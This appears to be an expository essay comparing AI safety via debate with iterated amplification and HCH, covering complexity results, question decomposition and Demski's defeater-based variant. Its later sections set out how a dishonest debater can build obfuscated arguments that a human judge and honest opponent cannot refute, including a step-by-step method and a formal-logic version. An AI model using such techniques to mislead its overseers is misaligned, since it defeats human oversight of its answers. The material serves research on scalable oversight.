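The more important difference is how mistakes get caught. Christiano and colleagues note that in amplification, an independent copy of X answers each subquestion. In debate, the answer comes from a debater who is defending a particular answer to the original question. The copy of X that counts the primes from 8 to 15 gains nothing by inflating the total, but nobody is trying to catch its mistakes. If it answers 3, H adds 4 and 3, and X learns that there are seven primes below 16. In debate, Alice has a motive to give the same wrong count, which Bob has a motive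 to expose.

Amplification needs X to be reliable on the subquestions that H asks, because errors pass upward unless H notices them. Debate needs an honest Alice who can defend any claim that Bob might attack, and a Bob who can find a false claim. In the debate about the primes below 16, Alice states only nine counts, but she has to be ready to give the right answer for all 31 in the tree, one for each range and each single number.

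### Debate query complexity

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge needs to read. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to reach the right verdict on every input. The judge can read from both the input and the debate transcript, and the transcript can be much longer than the part the judge reads.

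Suppose a circuit computes f. A circuit here is a network of simple gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one, and its size is the number of gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3.

The proof is a short game in which Alice argues that the output is 0 and Bob argues that it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice wrote 1 for the final output, he can point to that instead. If he finds neither, he accepts her computation.
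3. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂(size) bits, and then reads three more bits: the value of that gate and its two inputs.

If the correct output is 0, Alice can write down the correct value at every gate, and Bob has no mistake to point to. If the correct output is 1, Alice has to either make a mistake at some gate or write 1 at the end, and Bob can win in both cases.

For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads only 23 bits when Alice writes out everything, because Bob can jump straight to the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol closer to the prime-counting game. The debaters walk down the circuit one gate at a time until they reach an input bit, and the judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit, plus one. If the million gates form 1,000 levels, the judge reads 1,001 bits.

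In this example, the judge does far less work than the debaters. Alice has to get a million gates right, and Bob has to be able to find a single wrong one, so that the judge can read only 23 bits. Every gate also has to be simple enough for the judge to check, since Bob could point to any of them.

The paper's main theorem covers a much larger set of problems:

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }.

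Here n is the length of the input, and O(log n) means at most some constant times log n. PSPACE/poly is a version of PSPACE in which the computer also receives an advice string. The string's length is polynomial in n, and the string is the same for every input of length n.

To prove that every problem in PSPACE/poly needs only O(log n) queries, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from an ordinary debate with a polynomial-size circuit as its judge. At the end, Alice writes out the original judge's computation, and Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong. The new judge checks only that step. For the converse, a judge who makes O(log n) queries can look at only polynomially many places, whatever answers come back. A polynomial-size table can therefore describe everything the judge might do, and that table serves as the advice.

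If f depends on all n bits of its input, the judge also needs at least log₂ n queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is the minimum; their upper bound can be a few times higher. If the original judge's circuit had n³ gates, the bound would be about 63 queries, still a tiny fraction of the input.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited power as an open problem, along with how many human value judgments such a protocol would need. The bits in their theorem come from a fixed mathematical function, and the last step is always trivial logic. A judge of the two transit designs would have to settle a much less clear-cut question at the end of the path.

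### PSPACE in the ideal case

Under ideal conditions, both schemes can solve every problem in PSPACE, and they can do it using the same tree. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns setting the n variables of a logical formula to true or false. Alice wins if the finished formula is true, and Bob wins otherwise. The question is whether Alice can force a win. Every problem in PSPACE translates into a question of this form.

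In debate, Alice and Bob play the game once, and the judge checks whether their n choices make the formula true. If both play perfectly, the result answers the question, even though the tree of possible games has 2ⁿ leaves.

In amplification, the human asks one subquestion about whether Alice can win if the next variable is true, and another about whether she can win if it is false. One "yes" is enough if it is Alice's turn, but both answers must be "yes" if it is Bob's. The people answering those subquestions do the same for the next variable, and after n levels every variable has a value and only the formula is left to evaluate.

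The later post *Weak HCH accesses EXP* complicates this tie. It proves that amplification can also solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which contains PSPACE, by letting the recursion go much deeper. A person in HCH can ask a short question about the trillionth step of a computation, because the number one trillion takes only 13 digits to write. Answering it involves asking an equally short question about the step before, and so on back to the start, which makes the chain of questions enormous.

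The same post lists PSPACE for ordinary debate and NEXP for debate with cross-examination, in which one debater can question an earlier copy of the other. NEXP contains both PSPACE and EXP. Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE, but the other two results are lower bounds, so amplification and debate with cross-examination might go beyond the classes listed for them. Whether amplification or debate ranks higher depends on the allowed depth and the rules of the debate, so checking only one path doesn't give debate a consistent advantage.

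These theorems also don't show which real questions decompose. For each problem they cover, we can choose a suitable polynomial-time program to play the human, and the problem has an exact rule for splitting it. We have no such program or rule for a question like which transit system to choose.

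## Who chooses the decomposition

Without an exact rule for splitting a question, someone has to choose the parts. In amplification, a human or a model that imitates the human chooses them. In debate, the debaters choose them, and they may be much better at it than any person. If so, debate makes the finding condition easier to meet, because a debater could find a tree that no person would have found.

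### When a human asks the subquestions

In her AXRP interview with Filan (2021), Barnes works through the vacation question using HCH. The traveller asks which climates they like, what flights cost and whether their passport is ready. Separate copies of the traveller look up fares, the weather and travel restrictions, and the traveller then picks a place.

In iterated amplification, the traveller can choose badly by forgetting to ask about the passport even if every copy does its job perfectly, because nobody in the tree is responsible for noticing the omission. In debate, if Bob says Bali, Alice can win by mentioning the passport, so training pushes her to look for whatever the traveller would have overlooked.

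H asks subquestions one at a time rather than from a fixed list, and one of them can be "what have I forgotten?" Christiano and colleagues suggest that a very sophisticated X might even take over identifying useful subquestions. But X would learn to do this as it learns to answer any other question, by imitating H working with copies of X. H and those copies therefore have to find good subquestions before X can learn to suggest them.

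H′, the model that stands in for H during most of training, has a stricter limit. Irving and colleagues point out that supervised learning can improve on its training data only by removing unsystematic errors. H′ can learn to ask about passports every time if people forget to ask one time in ten, but it has no example to learn from if nobody ever asks.

Christiano and colleagues expect H′ to need few examples, because splitting a task is easier than solving it without help. This is plausible for the toy tasks, where a short program does all the splitting. But even among these, the two tasks with the most complicated splitting procedures needed 20,000 and 24,000 queries to H, while the others each needed 10,000 or fewer. On a hard proof, deciding what to ask may take most of the effort.

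### Explaining an answer and searching for one

Harth illustrates this difficulty by comparing an honest debater to a professor and a member of HCH to a student. Suppose the student wants to know whether there are infinitely many primes, and asks how many there are below 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The correct answers are 25, 168 and 1,229. The share of numbers that are prime falls from 25% to about 12%, which could suggest that the primes eventually run out, and further counts can't settle the question.

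*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* describes a more extreme case. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right, and the puzzle is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction with another fraction in its denominator, and so on) that solved the whole class of such puzzles. He explained that he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to his mind.

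Checking the answer is easy. If n is 288 and x is 204, the numbers on each side add up to 20,706. Ramanujan left almost 3,900 results, and mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. The post's argument is that reasoning in explicit steps can verify these results, but that there is no obvious reason it should reproduce the intuitions that led to them.

In 2018, Christiano invited objections like this in *Prize for probable problems*, which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety was doomed. One commenter asked whether amplification could recreate the kind of insight that arrives suddenly after hours or years of thinking about a problem. People can't observe how their brains produce such ideas, so it is unclear how they could break the process into subquestions.

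This objection is weaker against H′ than it first appears, because H′ copies H's choices and H doesn't have to explain where a subquestion came from. But H does have to think of the subquestion in the time available for one question, which rules out insights that take years.

Harth puts much of the blame on how few times a member of HCH can alternate between asking and learning. Each answer helps someone working on a hard problem understand it better and ask a better next question. In Harth's simple model, each answer multiplies the person's progress by 1 + c, so t questions multiply it by (1 + c)ᵗ. If a member of HCH has time for 20 questions and gains 10% from each, their progress grows about sevenfold, while the progress of someone who thinks for years and gains only 1% from each of 1,000 questions grows about 21,000-fold.

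Members of HCH can ask for help choosing their questions. Harth doubts that this helps much, because he thinks finding the perfect questions is roughly as hard as solving the problem. A debate avoids this difficulty if the debaters already understand the answer at the start.

A debater who understands the answer can also choose a decomposition that is easy for the judge to check. Harth gives the example of a linear algebra proof that splits into seven claims. One of them is that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, which a judge can check with school algebra without knowing what λ stands for. Only two of the seven would require explaining a concept from linear algebra. An opponent will probably attack one of those two, so the honest debater still needs a good explanation ready.

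Debate still requires a search for the proof. The professor once had to discover it or learn it from someone who had. In debate, the search happens during training, as the debaters try different arguments and training reinforces the ones that win. The finding condition still applies, but to the trained models rather than the human.

### The Answerer, the Questioner and the Checker

Irving and colleagues divide amplification among three models to compare it with debate. Christiano and colleagues combine two of these models, the Questioner and the Checker, into H′.

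| Model in amplification | What it does | What it learns from | Counterpart in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer | Answers a question | The Checker's answers | One debater |
| Questioner | Turns a question into subquestions | Human examples | The other debater |
| Checker | Combines the subanswers into an answer | Human examples | The judge |

The important difference is in the middle row, where amplification has a Questioner that imitates a human and debate has a second debater that trains against the first. Debate therefore has two powerful models and one stand-in for a human, while amplification has one powerful model and two stand-ins.

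The match is far from exact. In amplification, the Questioner proposes the parts and copies of the Answerer handle all of them, whereas in the prime-counting game, Alice proposes the parts and Bob chooses one to contest. Debate also gives feedback on a whole game and uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for winning, while amplification gives feedback on each step and, in its easiest versions, uses supervised learning. Irving and colleagues say designers could adjust all these features in either direction.

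From this comparison, they identify "an apparent advantage" of debate: it can work even if good subquestions are superhumanly hard to think of. A good subquestion here is a strong consistency check, meaning that its answer is likely to expose a wrong answer to the main question. People may have trouble finding one when the branching factor is so high that there are too many possibly relevant subquestions to go through.

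Their example is the vacation question. If there are 1,000 destinations and people can reliably compare two at a time, a debate needs only two statements. A human Questioner doesn't know which place would beat Alaska, so amplification needs something like a knockout tournament. The human asks for the best of the first 500 destinations and the best of the other 500, then compares the two winners. Each half is split the same way, and after ten levels only single destinations are left. A million destinations would take 20 levels, but the debate would still need only two statements.

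Irving and colleagues say that the amplification tree necessarily has logarithmic depth, meaning that the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations. This assumes a limit on how many subanswers a person can compare at once. Someone who could compare ten destinations at a time would need three levels for 1,000 destinations.

Even 20 levels isn't very deep. The extra levels require more rounds of amplification training and create more opportunities for error. X also has to learn to answer questions that nobody cares about, such as which of destinations 501 to 750 is best. But amplification can still answer the vacation question, because the human always knows how to split a list. The proof about primes is a better example of a subquestion that is hard to think of, because a tournament between possible proofs can't begin until someone has a way of producing them.

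### Searching by brute force

Shah isn't convinced that HCH has to find decompositions the way a student would. Amplification aims to approximate an enormous tree, perhaps of around 2¹⁰⁰ humans. He doesn't expect even a tree of a billion people to reason anything like an individual, since approaches closer to brute force become much more feasible with that many people.

The number of training rounds is plausible, even though the size of the tree sounds absurd. If everyone asks two subquestions, a tree with 99 levels below the top has about 2¹⁰⁰ people. With perfect imitation, each round of training adds one level, so training takes 99 rounds. Shah guesses that imperfect imitation might multiply this by 100, to about 10,000 rounds, which he still finds reasonable.

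Suppose the members of such a tree try every sequence of words from a vocabulary of 1,000. There are 10³⁰ sequences of ten words, about one for each person in the tree. "Any finite collection of primes leaves out at least one prime" has eleven words, and searching all sequences of that length takes 1,000 times as many people but only ten more levels, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Each further word requires another ten levels, and checking the candidates adds some more.

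Brute force therefore restores parity between the idealised schemes, at least for questions that have a reasonably short explanation people can check. The complexity results also support this. Besides its result for ordinary HCH, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* lists the class R for strong HCH, a version whose members can return to the same copies and refer other members to them. R contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve given unlimited time and memory.

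Harth excludes brute force because, as with chess, a trained model can't reproduce it. Near the top of the word search, the model would have to identify which opening words lead to a good explanation without trying every way to continue them. X can learn to do this only if good explanations have patterns it can recognise. Shah's factor of 100 allows for somewhat inaccurate imitation, but more rounds won't help if there is no shortcut to learn.

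The same limit applies to debaters. Alice can't search through 10³⁰ explanations before she speaks, and reinforcement learning can reward a brilliant split only if she sometimes produces one. The gap between models trained with the two schemes therefore depends on how well each scheme teaches a model to search. Irving and colleagues think both could benefit from repeated training in the style of AlphaZero. That program used search to find better moves in games such as Go, then learned to predict those moves without the search.

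Rare errors of judgment also matter much more in a wide search. In the discussion of Christiano's prize, the commenter eric_langlois warned that amplification can easily turn into a search over actions and outcomes, which fails if the human misjudges some of them. Suppose people accept only one bad explanation in a trillion. A search through 10³⁰ bad explanations would still find 10¹⁸ that people accept. HCH could assign more members to check each candidate, but they would have to think of the right checks, whereas in debate Bob has an incentive to find them.

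### Training the Questioner by self-play

Irving and colleagues concede that debate's advantage "goes away" if amplification trains its Questioner adversarially. The Questioner would then learn to ask whatever helps the Checker reveal inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. If the Answerer says Alaska, the Questioner might ask whether Bali would be better. If a copy of the Answerer says yes, the Checker can see that the two answers conflict. This process doesn't require a human to think of Bali, and it makes the tournament unnecessary.

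H normally asks subquestions to work out the answer, while an adversarial Questioner asks them to show that a proposed answer is wrong. Learning that Alaska isn't the best destination doesn't tell the Checker which one is, so the Answerer may have to learn from rewards and penalties instead of imitating a corrected answer. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications of amplification would also use rewards, with the team defining the reward and X being trained to maximise it.

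Designers could also train an adversary only to predict which subanswer is most likely to be wrong, so that a human can concentrate on it. The human, or H′, would still split each question. A perfect adversary could lead the human down to a bad leaf, as Bob does in the prime-counting game. This would save a lot of human effort, but it wouldn't help with questions that people don't know how to split.

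Debate can also become more like amplification. Irving and colleagues suggest training debaters on statements that humans provide. Debaters trained only on such statements would have the same limit as H′, and would never mention the passport if people never did.

Debate therefore has an advantage in choosing decompositions only when the standard versions of the two schemes are compared. The advantage comes from training the chooser to win instead of to imitate a person, and designers can do that in either scheme. Irving and colleagues describe debate as assuming that lying is harder than arguing against a lie when a human judges. Standard amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie when a human both judges and asks the questions, which is a stronger assumption wherever people are poor questioners.

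Removing the human questioner also has a drawback. H asks subquestions to find the answer, and H′ imitates H doing this. A Questioner trained by self-play asks whatever questions are rewarded, which could include ones that make a correct answer look inconsistent to the Checker. In debate, a debater defending a false answer is as free to choose the decomposition as an honest one.

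## Whether debate can do without decomposition altogether

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski (2020) argues that debate might be worth using even if hard questions don't decompose. He is unsure whether HCH would give very good answers and whether debate approximates HCH, so he looks for a reason to trust debate that assumes neither. His reason is that people can recognise what is wrong with a bad argument once someone explains it to them.

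### Bad arguments that someone can explain

Demski starts from Stuart Armstrong's No Indescribable Hellworld hypothesis, which holds that if an outcome violates a person's values, there is always some way to explain to that person why it is bad. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. He finds the conjecture reasonable, though not clearly true, because it is hard to see how something could violate our values if nobody could ever explain to us how it did.

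If people had a reliable source of defeaters, they could choose whichever option still seemed best after hearing the objections to each. Training a model to argue against options wouldn't provide such a source, because the model would learn to make clever arguments against good options too. Demski therefore assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters. If an objection is misleading, someone can explain why, and if that explanation is misleading, someone can explain why it is too, and so on.

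A defeater needs to cover much less than a decomposition. Someone can reject a transit design by pointing out that its tunnel would flood, without listing everything else that matters.

Armstrong's conjecture implies that a simple description of the flaw exists, but one commenter on the post pointed out that the judge must also see that the description fits the argument. Another commenter gave as an example the claim that nobody can explain where the universe came from without invoking God. The commenter thought a proper reply requires a technical account of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. That account takes far longer to teach than the claim takes to state, so in practice both sides trade short arguments that sound equally good.

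How often judges recognise a defeater probably depends on the subject. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that it is easy to tell who won a debate about the solution to a system of equations, or a game of Go. Its other examples of debate topics are where to have dinner and which of two immigration policies is better for society.

### Paying debaters to concede

Demski proposes a version of debate that isn't zero-sum.

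1. One debater makes a proposal.
2. The debaters take turns replying. The debate has some chance of stopping after each turn, and it ends when nobody has more to say.
3. After each reply, the judge decides whether it would defeat the previous statement if nothing defeated it in turn.
4. If it would, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the other loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0 for that turn.

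In his example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. Alice suggests buying a kitten. Bob objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so Bob gains 1 point and Alice loses 2. Alice replies that a friend named Sally would take the kitten, and that the people at work are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This convinces the judge too, so Alice gains 1 and Bob loses 2. Bob concedes, and both finish on −1. He would have finished on 0 if he had conceded at the start.

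Suppose Bob is considering a misleading objection, and Alice will certainly defeat it unless the debate stops first, which happens with probability p. His expected score is

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1.

This is negative whenever p is below one half, so he should concede. If the penalty were only 1 point, his expected score would be 1 − (1 − p) = p, which is always positive, so he would keep arguing in the hope of getting the last word. Because points accumulate, a debater who has lied once has no extra reason to lie again.

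But the larger penalty can discourage honest debaters from speaking up, as Shah pointed out in the comments. Suppose Alice opens with a lie and Bob can refute it, but Alice will find a convincing reply to his refutation with probability q. Ignoring later turns, Bob's expected score from refuting the lie is 1 − 2q, so he should stay quiet if q is above one half. In an ordinary zero-sum debate he would refute it anyway, because conceding means losing. Vojtech Kovarik had already argued for zero-sum payoffs on similar grounds, warning that other payoffs can give debaters a reason not to point out each other's flaws.

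Demski agreed that this was a serious problem, and later conceded that his payoffs would help only under rather strange assumptions. His case for debate can hold without those payoffs, because its central assumption is about defeaters rather than scoring.

### An argument tree made of objections

Shah also replied that the assumption about defeaters brings the argument tree back. Suppose debaters can find a defeater whenever one exists. Take a correct answer A, and let B be the best objection to it. B must be misleading, so it has a defeater C. An argument tree for A then contains these claims:

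- The best objection to A is B.
- B would defeat A if nothing defeated B.
- C defeats B, and nothing defeats C.

The claim that nothing defeats C splits in the same way, and the tree continues until one side runs out of objections and concedes. In the kitten example, A is the kitten, B is the possible move, and C is Sally's offer to take the kitten. If this construction works, Demski has derived the existence condition (that the question has a correct argument tree with leaves a human can check) rather than avoided it.

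The weakness is the claim that B is the best objection to A, which a judge can't verify without searching through every possible objection. Shah lets the judge accept this claim without checking it, because perfect debaters would have raised a better objection if there were one. Demski answers that the existence condition requires a human to verify every leaf, and that perfect play is far too complicated to verify. He does accept that a judge who already has perfectly trained debaters could rely on them for this leaf.

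Many ordinary arguments depend on a similar claim, such as the planner's claim that usefulness, cost and risk are enough to decide between the transit designs. In Harth's Ideal Debate, the judge must be able to verify that claim. In Demski's game, the judge instead accepts it if the opponent, who would gain by naming another consideration, doesn't name one. This makes the existence condition easier to meet, since the judge no longer has to check one kind of leaf. But it requires more of the debaters, who must find any objection that exists, even though an objection can exist that no one is able to find.

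Demski also objected that some correct answers have no convincing argument for them. Suppose Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and no evidence of this survives. "Fish" is the correct answer to "What did Plato eat for lunch that day?", but no argument tree supports it. Shah agreed, and said an honest debater would answer that nobody can know, or would guess from what ancient Greeks usually ate.

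The construction works if a correct answer means one with an argument that survives every objection. But then it shows only that the answers Demski's game can establish have trees, not that hard questions in general do. Shah accepted that the assumptions don't imply the existence condition in the broad form he first claimed.

### What the judge takes on trust

Demski's game probably can't settle some questions that ordinary debate can, because his judge assesses each statement on its merits, without assuming that the debater could defend it if challenged. In the debate about primes below 16, such a judge would have no reason to accept Alice's count for 0–7 just because Bob didn't challenge it.

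Demski therefore expects his version to reach only problems like those in NP. One example is planning a salesman's route through a list of cities, where the judge can add up the distances and an opponent can point out a wrong distance. Ordinary debate reaches PSPACE because its judge trusts claims that nobody challenges.

Demski had asked about this trust a few months earlier, in *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020). Christiano replied that when no debater challenges a statement, the judge should decide as if the debater who made it could have defended it. Demski worries that early in training, when debaters often can't defend their statements, the judge would have to pretend to believe claims that are frequently false.

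He suggests recovering the lost power by first training debaters with an unaided judge until their answers are trustworthy, then freezing those models. The next generation's judge can use the frozen models to run smaller debates about parts of the question. Repeating this with each generation lets the judge assess increasingly complex claims.

This is very close to amplification, because a judge who runs smaller debates about parts of a question is decomposing it and has to think of the right parts. Demski's argument therefore offers a way to do without decomposition only on questions where the judge can assess the whole argument after hearing the objections. Those questions may still be valuable, since finding a good answer can be much harder than judging one, but limiting debate to them gives up its ability to handle enormous trees, which was a large part of its appeal.

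### Arguments that never end

Suppose that honest arguments also have convincing but misleading defeaters. Alice and Bob can then always answer each other, and whoever speaks last wins. Shah's tree would never reach a final leaf, so he must also assume that the honest side eventually says something that has no convincing reply. Without this assumption, he argues, no scoring rule can guarantee honesty, because nothing in the game would let the debaters tell an honest statement from a dishonest one.

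The argument also has to end soon enough. One commenter imagined a debate in which Alice speaks for 10 minutes, Bob needs 20 to explain why she is wrong, Alice needs 40 to answer him, and so on. The tenth speech would last more than 85 hours. Shah thinks that presumably not every question has an argument tree that fits within a fixed number of levels.

Demski assumes that misleading replies are harder to find than honest ones. He prefers this to assuming that convincing replies run out, because he has no strong reason to think that people can resist every misleading argument a sufficiently intelligent opponent could construct. Under this assumption, debaters might become honest early in training and stay that way, because their first attempts at lying would be clumsy and lose.

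This is a claim about what training will find, whereas the original argument was about how perfect debaters would play. Demski said that spelling it out made him somewhat less confident in debate, since the new assumption would be hard to verify. The assumption also requires the debaters' ability to fall within a narrow range, good enough to find the honest objections but not good enough to find the misleading ones. A more capable model could fall outside that range even if a weaker one was within it.

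A dishonest debater might also refuse to engage with an honest tree that does end. In an example of Demski's, where simple sums stand for claims that the judge can't check directly, Alice says that 2 + 2 = 4 and supports it with three smaller sums. Bob doesn't dispute any of them. He says that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If Alice challenges 2 + 3 = 6, Bob can say that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on without end. Each claim follows from the next, so the mistake is always one level further down. Shah suggested that the rules could require the debate to explore both sides' arguments, which would take about twice as much work.

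### Circular arguments

A false claim can also end up supporting itself. Shah raised this problem in the comments on Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), which proposes another method related to debate. Market making trains one model to predict what a human will finally conclude, and another to find arguments that would move the human as far as possible from that prediction. Training continues until the predictions stop changing.

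Shah's example uses two false equations. The arguing model supports 8 − 5 = 2 by pointing out that the predicting model gives 8 as the answer to 2 + 5. It supports 2 + 5 = 8 by pointing out that the predicting model gives 2 as the answer to 8 − 5. Each inference is valid. If the equations were much longer, a person could check the inferences without being able to tell that both equations were false.

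The same thing can happen in HCH. One person receives the question "what is 100 + 100?" and asks someone else for 2 × 100. The second person, who doesn't know the original question, asks a third for 100 + 100. The third has nobody left to ask and guesses 150, which the others pass back up. If everyone splits the question this way, adding more people only makes the chain longer. Hubinger agreed that amplification needs people to break problems into parts that really are smaller.

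In debate, both debaters and the judge can see the whole path of the argument, so an opponent can point out that the argument has returned to a claim it was supposed to prove. Shah considers this an advantage over both amplification and market making, though he said he had barely thought about it. The opponent can do this only if the circular argument fits within the transcript. For longer circles, he hopes the debate would at least end in a stalemate, or that an honest debater could win by saying early on that there isn't enough time to settle the question.

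Another commenter suggested making debaters give up points to continue a line of argument. An honest debater would give up points until the argument reached a leaf the judge could check, and would then win. A debater with a circular argument could keep giving up points but would never reach such a leaf. If neither debater gave up points, the judge wouldn't trust either answer. The commenter thought this would also deal with infinite trees such as Bob's argument that 2 + 2 = 5.

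Amplification can avoid circles when a question has an obvious measure of size. In the shuffling task, H always asks about fewer shuffles, so a chain of subquestions can't return to the original question. Shah argues that most real questions have no such measure, and that a person may not notice when a subquestion is just the original in different words. This is less of a problem in debate, because an opponent has a reason to notice. But if Alice exposes a circle in Bob's argument, that doesn't show that her own answer is right. Under the payment rule, she can prove her answer only if it has an argument tree that reaches checkable leaves before the debate runs out of time.

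## Obfuscated arguments in debate

A debater can defeat an honest opponent with an argument for a false answer, even if the argument isn't circular and ends at leaves that a judge could check. This happens when the opponent knows that the answer is false, and so that some leaf must be wrong, but can't tell which one. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They ran into it while testing debate with people and had no fix for it.

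When an argument is obfuscated, the judge can't infer from one sound path that the whole tree is sound, because Bob can steer toward a mistake only if he knows at each split which half contains it. If he has no idea, he can only guess, and the debate ends at a random leaf. If the judge is initially 50% confident in Alice's tree, and the tree has 1,024 leaves and at most one mistake, finding that a random leaf is sound raises that confidence to only 50.02%.

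Irving and colleagues recognised in 2018 that the best strategy might be too hard for real debaters to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can often create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language, on questions that don't involve any famously hard computation.

### Debates about physics problems

In the experiments, people who knew a lot of physics debated the answers to physics problems in front of judges who knew little. This gap stood in for the one between an advanced model and its human overseer. The judges were crowd workers, and the first ones were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so Barnes and Christiano added a screening test. They accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the real problems would still be hard for them. Another person, who knew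 about as much physics as the judges and didn't see the debate, answered the debaters' questions about what a problem's wording meant.

The debaters played to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules when they found a way for dishonesty to pay.

| Problem | Rule added |
|---|---|
| A debater dodges questions and steers away from weak points | Each side lists its claims and objections, and the next round covers only one of them |
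| Claims are true but give a misleading impression together | Each round includes the question of which answer the claims support, and the debate can move to that question |
| Debaters argue about what counts as true | The judge picks the better of two answers |
| A debater uses a word in two senses | Cross-examination |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question | Choosing where the debate goes next costs part of the chooser's score |
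| A debater overstates how likely a claim is | Scores depend on the probabilities that the debaters state |

Cross-examination came out of a debate about what happens to the water level when floating icebergs with different things inside them melt. On AXRP, Barnes recalled a debater who used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus an air bubble in another. The difference matters because a floating iceberg displaces a volume of water equal to about nine-tenths of the volume of its ice, but a smaller share of the combined volume of ice and bubble. A judge who saw only one part of the argument would have no reason to notice the switch.

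The general trick is for a debater to make a vague claim, X, and then argue that X implies their answer. If the opponent attacks X, the debater gives it a weak meaning that is easy to defend. If the opponent attacks the implication, the debater gives X a stronger meaning.

To prevent this, the system saves a copy of the debater after each statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it answers at random, the opponent can ask several times and show the judge the contradiction. If it always gives the same answer, the opponent can predict that answer, because it is a copy of the same model, and attack whichever part of the argument fails under it.

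Barnes first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need, but there would have been far too many. She credits Chelsea Voss with the idea of questioning an earlier version of the debater instead. This doesn't work directly with people, who can't be copied. One substitute was to let debaters go back and revise their moves after an unexpected answer, and another was to bring in a teammate who could see the debate only up to the disputed statement.

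Scoring a debate as a simple win or loss rewards exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Bob says 98% and Alice says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the true outcome a higher probability, Alice wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score the debaters by how much evidence the outcome provides for one stated probability over the other. With natural logarithms, Alice gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so she loses about 0.09 points on average by exaggerating.

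None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying. They published three examples, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of subquestions in which the dishonest answers at one level should imply the dishonest answer above them. Somewhere in each tree, either an answer is wrong or an implication fails. At the early branch points it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the mistake except by checking every node.

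The honest arguments drawn for comparison were also long. They had around 30 nodes with less than half the tree filled in, and one about three icebergs had more than 20 nodes when only one branch had reached a leaf. The two sides' probabilities at the leaves were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. The honest debater would probably have lost the iceberg debate if it had gone to one of the nodes, because its author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it.

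This evidence is only suggestive. The write-up presents example trees instead of win rates, and nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. On AXRP, Barnes cautioned that the effect hadn't been "robustly experimentally shown". She and her colleagues had come up with a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone could probably get good at making them with practice. She was pessimistic herself but didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced. Trained models might also be much better than people at this strategy, so a human debater's failure to produce a good obfuscated argument wouldn't be very reassuring.

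### How to construct an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano describe a general method, which works roughly as follows.

1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Check that the subclaim would support the answer if it were true, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
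4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Defend those two claims in the same way, and keep going.

If the answer is wrong, step 4 always introduces a mistake. Either the subclaim is false, or it is true and doesn't imply the answer. Because the subclaim is about 50% likely to be true, the mistake is equally likely to be in either place, and each repetition halves Bob's chance of following it. Alice collects false subclaims that she can treat as true for the rest of the debate. With enough of them, she can easily defend a false answer.

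Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either. If she did, Bob would probably know too, since the debaters can be two copies of one model. Cross-examination doesn't help Bob, because a copy of Alice can't reveal what she doesn't know.

### One false leaf in 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where the probabilities are exact. The statement P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q", and it is false only when P is true and Q is false. Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

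- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together these imply F, so one of them must be false. If A is false, it is claim (1). If A is true, it is claim (2). Alice then picks two more statements with a 50% chance of being true, B to defend claim (1) and C to defend claim (2). This gives her four leaves:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Exactly one of the four is false:

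| Is A true? | Is the next statement true? | False leaf |
|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | 1.1 |
| No | B is false | 1.2 |
| Yes | C is true | 2.1 |
| Yes | C is false | 2.2 |

For example, if A and B are both false, B ⇒ A is true, so leaf (1.2) has a true premise and a false conclusion, which makes it false. If the truth values of A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one.

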